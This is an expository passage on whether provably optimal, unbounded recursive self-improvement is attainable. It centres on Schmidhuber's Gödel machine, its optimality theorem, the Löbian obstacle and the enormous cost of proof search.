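# Provably optimal and unbounded recursive self-improvement: why the theoretical ideal is argued to be out of reach

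## What would provably optimal, unbounded self-improvement be?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a computer program improves itself, or builds a better successor, and thereby gets better at finding further improvements. The program may alter its code, its parameters or the tools around it. Many such self-modifications improve nothing. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own code only to escape detection. He also excludes programs that only acquire more memory. Such a program runs better, but it has not become better at improving itself, as a program that designed a faster kind of memory might.

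In its most demanding form, recursive self-improvement would require an ideal machine that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite was the best one available. The machine would also keep finding such rewrites without end. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the proof-based part of this ideal most exactly in the Gödel machine, a design he set out in *Gödel Machines* (2003). Nobody has built a machine that meets the full description, and critics have argued on several separate grounds that nobody can.

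### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting a long chain of improvements comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

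In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later laid the steps out as a mathematical induction. In his version, the first machine to exceed human intelligence builds a second that exceeds it by at least a fixed margin, the second builds a third, and after enough steps the result is far beyond any human. Each step rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good offered no separate defence of that thesis. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". He treats the matter as one of returns on investment, asking whether ability that goes back into improvement keeps yielding more ability.

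Good's argument doesn't involve proof or require a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats his idea as a feedback process in technological development, which AI systems, people and automated tests can carry on together, as AI research loops now partly do. Good's chain therefore differs from Schmidhuber's machine, and a theorem against one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

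### Three claims in one phrase

"Provably optimal, unbounded self-improvement" combines three claims: the program has proved that each change is beneficial, each change is the best available, and the series of changes has no upper limit. A very small example is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a program can replace its routine for sorting lists of nine numbers with a better one. The routine is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are out of order. The obvious network, which repeatedly compares neighbours, has 36 steps. Say the program finds a 30-step network and proves that it works. The proof is easy because, by a standard theorem, a network that sorts all 512 lists of nine zeros and ones will sort any list of nine numbers. If fewer steps count as better, the program has proved its change beneficial. But the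 change is not the best possible, because the smallest network that works has 25 steps. That minimum also means that a program starting from 36 steps can improve at most eleven times.

Now suppose the program copies a 25-step network from an old library and keeps it because it sorted a thousand random lists correctly. The change is the best available, but the program hasn't proved that, or even that the network always works. Similarly, human engineers had long had a 35-step network for eleven numbers before *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proved that no smaller one exists.

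To make the series of improvements unbounded, the program could move on to lists of ten numbers, then eleven, then twelve, and so on, on a machine with unlimited memory. At each length, it writes a routine tailored to that length and keeps it if it beats the general-purpose routine in a timing test. If a tailored routine wins at every length, the number of lengths the program sorts faster than before will grow without limit. But the program has not proved any of these gains, and each routine may be much slower than the best possible one.

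The claims can also conflict. Once the program has proved that 25 steps is the minimum for nine numbers, it has proved that this series of improvements is over. All three claims can be true only if "best available" means the best change possible at that moment, and if the task leaves room for further improvement.

"Best" also depends on which class of programs was searched. Google DeepMind published a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers, found by its learning system AlphaDev, and reported proving, by enumerating roughly 10³² programs, that no shorter one exists. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, produced two shorter ones. Loops are an easy way to save instructions, and Neri suggests that DeepMind may have had in mind only programs without branches.

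"Beneficial" also depends on the measure used. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself, as judged by some evaluator. The choice of measure matters in sorting, for example. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) describes sorting code built from sorting networks. Counting comparisons and swaps gave no reason to expect a real advantage, but the code ran significantly faster because modern processors can carry out several instructions at once. A program that accepted only the gains it could prove by counting steps would have rejected this code.

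Self-improvement can continue forever without being unbounded, because the gains can shrink so quickly that their total stays below a fixed limit. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is more intelligent than the last, but the total increase levels off at about 21% above the starting point. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% improvement and the second 3%, and after a few more passes no further improvement is possible.

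Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that running the same software faster does not change what it can ultimately do, and that a machine able to build its own equal may still be unable to improve itself without limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between proving that a change is an improvement by some measure and proving that the agent can now solve problems it could not solve before. Yampolskiy considers it an open question whether any program can make infinitely many worthwhile improvements. Hall reports that many researchers had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy" after decades of learning programs that stopped making progress. He himself thought unlimited improvement was possible, and his main example was the scientific community.

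### The vocabulary of proof and computation

A *formal system* consists of *axioms*, which are its starting statements, and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A *proof*, in the sense used here, is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check it line by line. For example, suppose s(x) is the number after x, and the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). The second axiom gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), and the first axiom reduces the right-hand side to s(s(0)). Since s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2, this proves that 1 + 1 = 2. Axioms can also describe a computer. One of Schmidhuber's examples states that the counter marking the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.

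A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but not every consistent system is sound. For example, a system whose only axiom is that a certain computer's memory never makes an error is consistent, but it is unsound if the memory sometimes does. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, even a sound one, cannot prove some true statements.

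*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a test of proposed changes as sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. A test that rejects every change is therefore sound, because it never approves a change that isn't an improvement.

A function is *computable* if some program stops with the right answer for every input. Whether a whole number is prime, for example, is computable. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. An undecidable question can still be answered for some inputs. It is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print one word will stop, even though no single method works for all programs.

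To choose between changes whose results are uncertain, an agent needs a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes. *Expected utility* is the average score, weighted by probability. Suppose a rewrite has a 90% chance of saving 10 seconds and a 10% chance of wasting 50. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 seconds saved. Good described rationality as maximising expected utility, but added that one has to allow for the time and effort that theorising takes. If the program spends 6 seconds working out that the rewrite would save 4, it loses 2 seconds on average by considering and making the change.

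*Order-of-growth notation* describes how fast the work increases with the size of a problem. To sort n items, a simple method takes O(n²) steps and a good one takes O(n log n). For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps versus twenty million. With exponential growth, O(2ⁿ), a problem of size 100 takes more than 10³⁰ steps. The notation ignores constant factors, so a program that takes 3n steps and one that takes 3 billion times n are both O(n). A program can therefore be optimal in this notation but too slow to use in practice.

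### Three senses of "unattainable"

Calling the ideal unattainable can mean three very different things: that it is logically impossible, that it is possible but requires too many resources, or that it is possible only for an agent that meets conditions no real agent meets.

Logical impossibility is the strongest kind of barrier, and faster hardware cannot overcome it. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always stops can be a sound and complete test of improvement when any program may be a candidate. But the proof applies only under those conditions, and they also show that a program can reliably pick out an improvement from a finite list if it judges each candidate by its behaviour within a time limit.

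Limited computing power is a different sort of barrier. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) reports that the proof that nine numbers need 25 steps took more than ten years of computing time, spread over many processors. The first version of the program to check that proof would have needed about twenty more years. Better algorithms can lower this barrier, and five years later one had settled the cases of eleven and twelve numbers. Yampolskiy judges the general method, which searches all programs up to some length for one that is provably better, to be optimal in theory and infeasible in practice. Schmidhuber separates the limits of computing power from those of logic in his own design, the Gödel machine. Even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore improvements that it cannot prove from its axioms, and a realistic one must also ignore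 those that it cannot prove in the time and memory it has.

The speed explosion, as Chalmers calls it, is the clearest example of self-improvement that depends on a condition no real agent meets. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years. The arithmetic is correct, but speed would have to keep doubling forever, and as Chalmers says, the laws of physics do not allow that. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes a similar condition for provably optimal self-modification, which is that the agent must have complete self-knowledge. An agent can come closer to or further from meeting such a condition, so it matters how much of the guarantee still holds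 when the condition is only nearly met.

The arguments against the ideal differ in which of these senses they support. Estimates of how long a search for proofs would take concern whether the ideal is practical. Theorems about undecidable questions, and about whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, are results of logic, but they apply only to the kinds of agents and tests they describe. Doubts about whether anyone could write down correct axioms for a real machine and its surroundings concern the assumptions. An argument may also count against only one of the three claims. If proofs turn out to require too much computation, that counts against a program that insists on proof but not against one that keeps whatever passes a timing test.

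## How does the Gödel machine work, and what does its theorem prove?

In a Gödel machine, a program applies one test, which combines proof and optimality, to proposed rewrites of its own code. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, the machine's designer explains that the right software turns any ordinary computer into a Gödel machine, but that it still cannot compute anything an ordinary computer can't.

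### The solver and the searcher

The initial software, which Schmidhuber calls p, has two parts. The *problem solver* deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot or looking for short routes on a map. It can be any existing program, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* runs alongside it and looks for rewrites of p and for proofs that they are worth making. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), MIRI's interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was building such a machine, adds a scheduler that divides the computer's time between the two. The proof searcher can rewrite all three parts, including itself.

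The searcher runs many small programs called *proof techniques*, each of which builds a proof as it runs, using six special instructions. One, for example, copies an axiom into the proof, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Only these six can alter the proof, so an invalid line can never get into it. Another instruction places a candidate rewrite in an area of memory called *switchprog*. The candidate is a program that may change a single line of p or replace all of it.

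The instruction *state2theorem* reads part of the memory and adds a line to the proof stating what was there and when, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. This lets the machine use what it has observed of the world in its proofs, and run a program to learn the output instead of deriving it. But reading memory can change it. For instance, the counter that marks the current instruction advances while the machine is reading it. The instruction therefore checks whether the memory would change during reading, and if so, it adds nothing to the proof.

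Steunebrink faced the same difficulty in practice. He told MIRI that he had built a system, Sleight, that could pause a running process at about 50 million points per second to inspect or change it. He considered that part of the problem solved. The Gödel machine was still unfinished in 2013, and he was working on how to describe the system's own instructions inside a program that the system runs.

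### The axioms

To prove anything about the effects of a rewrite, the searcher needs premises about the computer, its surroundings and its goal. The initial software contains them as a formal system, A. Schmidhuber sorts the axioms into six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
- Reward axioms assign points to inputs, and costs to computation and to outputs. In one example, the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
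- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may allow any world whose behaviour a program could compute, or they may fix every future input in advance.
- Axioms of arithmetic, probability and symbol handling allow the searcher to calculate. With them it might prove, for instance, that a certain input will appear within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%.
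- Initial-state axioms record what the memory held at the start, including p.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

The program p can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as programs that print their own code contain everything needed to reconstruct themselves.

The usual utility function is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including everything in its memory, and Env is the state of the environment. The reward at step τ is r(τ), the current step is *time*, and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime, which may be unknown. E_μ is the expected value when the environment behaves according to the probability distribution μ, and the vertical bar means "given". So u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber also allows other goals that can be written as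 a formula, such as the best possible result in the worst case. Every step of proof search uses one of the machine's remaining steps, so u already accounts for the time spent searching.

### The target theorem

Before the machine can run switchprog, it must prove this statement:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol t₁ stands for a particular step in the near future, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and the environment at that step. *Switchbit* is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at t₁, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine continues with p. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) means the machine's state at t₁ with switchbit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left-hand side is the expected utility of running switchprog at t₁, and the right-hand side is the expected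 utility of continuing with p. The machine only has to prove which is larger, without calculating either number.

The statement must refer to a future step because checking takes time, and the machine's state changes in the meantime. When a proof technique calls the instruction *check*, the machine tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem and whether enough time remains before t₁. If both hold, the machine sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog; otherwise the search continues. The initial software has no other way to set the bit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog can overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs.

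The rewrites can be small, such as changing the searcher's share of the machine's time or changing the solver so that it runs experiments. They can also be much larger. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building itself faster hardware.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

A program that accepts any change that improves on its current code can get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse, although a large change would make it much better. The target theorem seems to leave the machine open to this problem, because it mentions only one candidate. Schmidhuber responds with Theorem 4.1, the Global Optimality Theorem. If the utility function is formal and A is consistent, then any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting switchprog now has higher utility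 than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short. At t₁ the machine can either run switchprog or leave switchbit at 0. If it leaves the bit at 0, it keeps running p, which contains the searcher. The expected utility of continuing therefore already includes every other rewrite the searcher might find later, with the reward each would bring and the time it would take to find. If those prospects made waiting at least as good as switching, the target theorem would be false. But the machine has just proved the theorem, so switching now is better than waiting, provided that its proofs are reliable.

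Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate the design in a different formal framework. They stress that the test compares two whole futures for the machine, not just the current program and a candidate. They also point out that the argument depends only on the proof, not on how it was found.

The optimality theorem adds very little to the target theorem. Once the right-hand side of the inequality includes all later rewrites, proving the inequality also proves optimality. The design avoids getting stuck because it requires a much stronger proof before each change, but that proof still has to be found.

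As Schmidhuber acknowledges, "globally optimal" also means optimal only relative to the chosen initial searcher. Suppose, in the example of sorting networks for nine numbers again, that a machine with a 36-step network has found the 30-step one. A 25-step network exists, but this machine's searcher would not find it within the machine's lifetime. The 30-step network can still be globally optimal in the theorem's sense, because waiting would not lead to a better one. A worse searcher therefore makes the standard easier to meet. If the searcher would never find another rewrite, any change that beats leaving the code alone is globally optimal.

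Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥" in the target theorem. The machine then changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and the theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting. Under this rule, a long series of self-modifications might include no improvements. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and leave the other decisions for later. He suggests that such limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones.

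### Later rewrites and changes of goal

Schmidhuber claims that the Gödel machine collapses all "meta-levels" of learning into one, so it doesn't need an endless series of overseers, each judging changes to the one below. The searcher is part of p, so switchprog can rewrite it, and the machine judges that rewrite by the same measure as any other, the expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. This measure includes the effects of any further rewrites the new code would make. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) uses this to explain why later self-changes should not be destructive. The machine makes its first change only after proving that the change is useful when all the later changes it leads to are taken into account.

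The machine may not prove every later change beneficial, because its new code may stop using proofs if the machine has proved that stopping is worthwhile. Schmidhuber doesn't expect this in many cases, but he describes a world where reward comes from repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, and where the machine may delete its proof searcher. The guarantee also concerns expected reward, so an individual change may still turn out badly. To prove a change beneficial when the successor relies on the same formal system, the machine also has to deal with the Löbian obstacle, its inability to prove that system sound.

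The utility function is part of the code that the machine can rewrite, but the machine can change it only if the change is useful according to the present function, because both sides of the target theorem use that function. Schmidhuber argues that this stops the machine from installing a "bogus" utility function, one that promises huge rewards in the near future for no good reason. Suppose that a robot's present function counts the parcels it delivers, and that a candidate function would give it a million points a second for standing still. After the rewrite the robot would deliver nothing, so the present function gives the rewrite a low score. The machine might, however, adopt a function that ranks all outcomes in the same order but takes less time to compute. Similarly, it may add a theorem it has already derived as a new axiom, to save deriving it again, if it can prove under the old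 axioms that doing so is useful.

The proof requirement is the only protection for the goal. Zhang and colleagues note that the machine can overwrite the memory that holds its axioms, and in Schmidhuber's design those axioms include the utility function. A faulty axiom that let the machine prove a false target theorem could therefore also cause it to lose its goal. The proof requirement does not help if the original utility function poorly expressed what the designers wanted, because the machine will evaluate every proposed correction by that same function.

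### A worked example

Suppose a machine will live for 10¹² steps and one of the solver's routines uses 10% of them, or 10¹¹, spread evenly over its life. Very early on, the searcher finds a rewrite that halves the number of steps the routine needs and takes 10⁶ steps to install. Each step saved earns the machine one extra point. The rewrite saves 5 × 10¹⁰ steps, so after subtracting the installation steps, the machine gains 49,999,000,000 points. The rewrite would still produce a net gain if the machine had little more than 20 million steps left to live.

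This calculation shows that making the rewrite is better than never changing anything. It does not prove the target theorem, because a machine that doesn't make the rewrite will go on searching. Suppose that after another 10⁹ steps it would find a rewrite that cuts the routine's original step count by 90% and also takes 10⁶ steps to install. By then the routine has done only 0.1% of its lifetime's work. Waiting therefore saves 90% of the remaining 9.99 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 89,909,000,000 points after subtracting the installation steps. If the current rewrite would delete the searcher, the machine would lose almost 40 billion points by making it, and the target theorem is false.

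If the rewrite does not change the searcher, the machine can make both improvements. It uses 10⁶ steps to install this rewrite, saves 5 × 10⁷ steps while the search continues, and still adopts the better rewrite later. Switching now therefore gains 49 million points, as long as it does not slow the search. Each step of delay in adopting the better rewrite loses 0.04 points, so a delay of more than about 1.2 billion steps would cancel the gain. A rewrite that erased two billion steps' worth of stored search results would fail for this reason, even though it halves the number of steps the routine takes.

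So the machine needs both a proof about the routine and a proof of a limit on how much it could gain by waiting. That limit depends on what its own searcher would find, when it would find it, and whether the rewrite would interfere. Sometimes the limit is easy to prove. Schmidhuber describes a solver that begins with a very long setup phase, in a world where the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. Suppose each step of pressing earns one point and setup earns nothing. A rewrite that starts the pressing takes ten steps to install, and finding any other rewrite would take at least 100 steps. Waiting would then lose at least 100 points, compared with ten for switching now, whatever the searcher might find.

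Schmidhuber's other example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. He thinks it may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worthwhile, since installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. Intuitively, the machine would find the same things sooner.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the machine cannot turn this sort of intuition into a proof. A consistent formal system of the relevant strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule out a hidden contradiction in its axioms. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the machine kept searching, it might find an invalid justification for a rewrite that happened to be the best possible one. That may be very unlikely, but the machine cannot prove that it won't happen, and so cannot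 prove that switching now is strictly better. Doubling the searcher's speed doesn't avoid the problem, because a contradiction could also justify a disastrous rewrite, which a faster searcher would reach sooner. The lever example does avoid it, since no accident can earn more than the maximum. Their argument therefore allows for some target theorems, but mainly in worlds where the machine has very little left to improve.

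### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 4.1 assumes that A is consistent, and Zhang and colleagues keep this assumption in their version. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still be unsound. If the axioms listed an instruction as taking one step when it really takes ten, a valid proof could lead the machine to make itself slower. Fallenstein and Soares state the stronger condition for their own, very similar design, which is that one has to believe that what the system proves is true. The machine needs axioms that are sound, at least in what they imply about its rewrites. It also needs a goal that someone has managed to write as a formula.

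The theorem also applies only once the machine has found a proof, and it does not guarantee that the machine ever will. A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a forum post about machines that reason about their own proofs, argued that the machine's first rewrite will probably look like a jump straight to the best strategy, because a rewrite has to beat everything the machine might find later. In simple cases such as the lever, the machine can find such a rewrite. In more complex cases, the best strategy may be impossible to compute, or impossible to prove best from the axioms, and the commenter saw no reason why the search should ever end.

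That somewhat overstates the difficulty. As the gain of 49 million points shows, a rewrite that keeps the searcher running doesn't have to be final, only a better starting point than the current code. But the machine then has to prove that the rewritten version will go on to search and choose at least as well, and Fallenstein and Soares say it cannot prove this kind of claim about itself.

Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. Moser and colleagues proved that any sound test must miss some improvements. In such an environment, the machine would run its original solver for its whole life and spend part of its time on a search that never succeeds. Theorem 4.1 would still hold, because it covers only the rewrites that a machine makes, and this machine would make none.

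## How long would the search for proofs take?

Even if a target theorem has a proof, the Gödel machine has to find it before its lifetime ends. The most direct method is to check every string of symbols, in order of length, until one is a valid proof of the theorem. But there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits encode only about 125 typed characters.

Schmidhuber has the initial searcher look for proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. For instance, a machine can prove that a network sorts nine numbers by checking all 512 lists of zeros and ones. The written proof has 512 parts, but a loop of a few instructions can produce them all.

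### Sharing time among programs

The search method is adapted from *universal search*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Universal search runs all possible programs in parallel and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, if a program of l bits would take t steps on its own to produce a correct answer and check it, universal search needs at most about 2ˡ × t steps.

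A machine can quickly check a proof about the value of a self-modification, so Levin's method can handle the search for such proofs. The machine can't easily check that value by trying the modification, because, as Schmidhuber points out, testing a single way of behaving could take its whole life.

Schmidhuber's version, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), starts by giving each proof technique w a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions and w consists of l(w) of them, a simple choice is P(w) = K^(−l(w)), the chance of writing w by picking instructions at random. The search then runs in phases, with a budget of 2 steps in the first, 4 in the second and 2ⁱ in phase i. In phase i, BIOPS runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then erases that technique's temporary results. Because no complete technique is the beginning of another,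 the probabilities add up to at most 1, so each phase stays within its budget.

Suppose w would need f steps to write a proof of the target theorem. It succeeds in the first phase where 2ⁱ × P(w) is at least f, so the budget 2ⁱ must be at least f/P(w). Because the budget doubles with each phase, the budget of that phase is less than 2f/P(w), and the budgets of all phases so far add up to less than 4f/P(w). Erasing the temporary results at most roughly doubles this total.

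Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 states the result in order-of-growth notation. If w needs f(k) steps for a task of difficulty k, BIOPS needs O(f(k)/P(w)) steps. Since 1/P(w) doesn't depend on k, this is O(f(k)), so BIOPS is at most a constant factor slower than the best technique, however hard the tasks become.

### The size of the constant

The constant can be enormous. If a language has 64 instructions and a technique is 20 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 64²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would then need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe, for every step the technique takes.

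A machine running at this speed for a century would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ steps. A technique of 14 instructions would get at most about 160 of them, and one of 15 instructions would get fewer than three, too few to run through it once.

Faster hardware helps very little, because a computer must be 64 times faster to reach techniques one instruction longer. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006) describes computing power per euro as growing roughly a thousandfold per decade. Even at that rate, gaining ten instructions would take about 60 years.

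Prior knowledge helps far more. Suppose the designers add a few useful theorems to the axioms, so that the technique no longer has to derive them and needs only 10 instructions. Then 1/P(w) falls to 2⁶⁰, and the same computer needs about one second for each step of the technique. A technique that takes 1,000 steps would succeed within an hour or two, including the time for repeated phases and erasing. The designers could get the same result by adding instructions that each do the work of several old ones, or by giving useful techniques a higher initial probability.

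The search time therefore depends almost entirely on what the machine starts with. At the end of his paper, Schmidhuber asks but does not answer which generally useful theorems one should add as axioms to make a practical machine.

The machine can also build up such knowledge itself. If its searcher survives the first rewrite, it can store the technique that worked and spend half of its later search time on techniques that begin with the stored one. If the technique for the second proof consists of the 20 stored instructions followed by five new ones, the factor is about 2 × 64⁵, or two billion, instead of 64²⁵. On the same computer, each step of the technique would then take two billionths of a second. But the machine can make this saving only after it has found its first proof.

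### Three other optimal designs

Marcus Hutter, whose work Schmidhuber considers closest to his own, designed three systems that are also optimal in some mathematical sense. AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every environment a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute its choices exactly. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but one can never be sure that it has.

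AIXI(t,l) is a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the response to it. Each program must also estimate its own future reward, and the agent keeps only programs that have a proof, at most L bits long, that they never overestimate it. In every cycle, the agent runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

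During setup, the agent goes through all 2ᴸ possible proofs. Schmidhuber gives the setup time as order L × 2ᴸ, while *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives L² × 2ᴸ, because checking each proof takes about L² steps. The difference hardly matters, since both figures are above 10³⁰⁰ when L is 1,000. After setup, each cycle takes up to t × 2ˡ steps, or about 10³⁰ × t for programs of 100 bits.

HSEARCH, which Hutter (2002) describes, solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs, to find programs that provably give the right answers within some time limit. It spends another 10% working out what those limits are for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit. For every program p that provably solves the problem, the total time on input x is at most

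5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p(x)) + c_p

Here t_p(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on x. For example, if somebody could prove that a much faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers exists, HSEARCH would already be within about a factor of five of that method's proven speed on large enough tables, without being given the method.

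But HSEARCH first has to find the proof, and c_p is the number of steps this takes. For a proof of l bits, c_p is about 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ × l², or roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps for 1,000 bits. Because c_p is added to the running time instead of multiplying it, it becomes negligible for sufficiently large inputs, but nobody will ever have inputs that large. Hutter presents the result as a warning about big O notation, in which 10⁴² counts as O(1).

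### Can the machine speed up its own search?

Schmidhuber's answer to the problem of constants is that the Gödel machine may replace its original searcher, BIOPS, as soon as it proves that doing so is worthwhile. Universal search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) have fixed search procedures, so they always suffer from slowdowns that he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The Gödel machine's utility function counts every step, including constants, and he argues that once the machine has made a good replacement early in its life, the original searcher's limits need not matter.

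The reply shows that the slowdown need not be permanent, but the original searcher still has to find the first replacement. If the shortest technique that proves its value has 20 instructions, the machine in the example above must wait about 40 billion years for every step of that technique before it can speed up. The rewrite also has to be powerful. Doubling the searcher's speed, which is Schmidhuber's example of an easily justified change, lets it reach techniques only one-sixth of an instruction longer. A rewrite that changes the probabilities P(w) could do much more, but the machine would have to prove that the new probabilities are better.

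The designers could avoid the wait by starting with a much better searcher, if one exists. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem would still hold, because it applies to any initial searcher.

### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a partial answer. A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Hutter estimates that checking a proof of n bits takes about n² steps, so deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n bits is in NP. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

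No one knows whether P equals NP. If it does, some program finds every proof in a time that grows as a power of the proof's length, although the power could be too large for practical use. If it doesn't, every search method must be slow on some statements, but those may not be the statements that a self-improving machine needs to prove.

Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis is that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial, so it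 doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

The refutation removes one reason for thinking that proof search must take exponential time, but it doesn't provide a faster search. The term √log n grows so slowly that it only doubles when the number of variables rises from a hundred to a hundred million. Translating proof search into 3-SAT also makes the problem bigger. The usual translation needs variables for each step of the check, so a proof of 1,000 bits would give at least a million variables. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm would take about 10^117,000 steps, while the direct method would try about 10^301 strings. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which found a separate refutation, likewise wrote that the result has no bearing on solving such formulas in practice.

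### AI systems that find proofs

These results are about the hardest cases. The progress of AI systems is better evidence for theorems that people want to prove. In 2006, Schmidhuber considered whether automated theorem proving was too hard for his design, since the programs of the time could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help. He replied that important proofs increasingly relied on automated search, and that people and Gödel machines face the same fundamental limits.

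By late 2026 the premise of that question was out of date. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and obtained 372 groups of related results, most of which took an average of about three hours of computing each. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours of computing per group.

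Harder problems can take much more work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, to prove that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. That is about a century of work for a single agent, but far fewer than 10³⁶ steps multiplied by the length of the argument.

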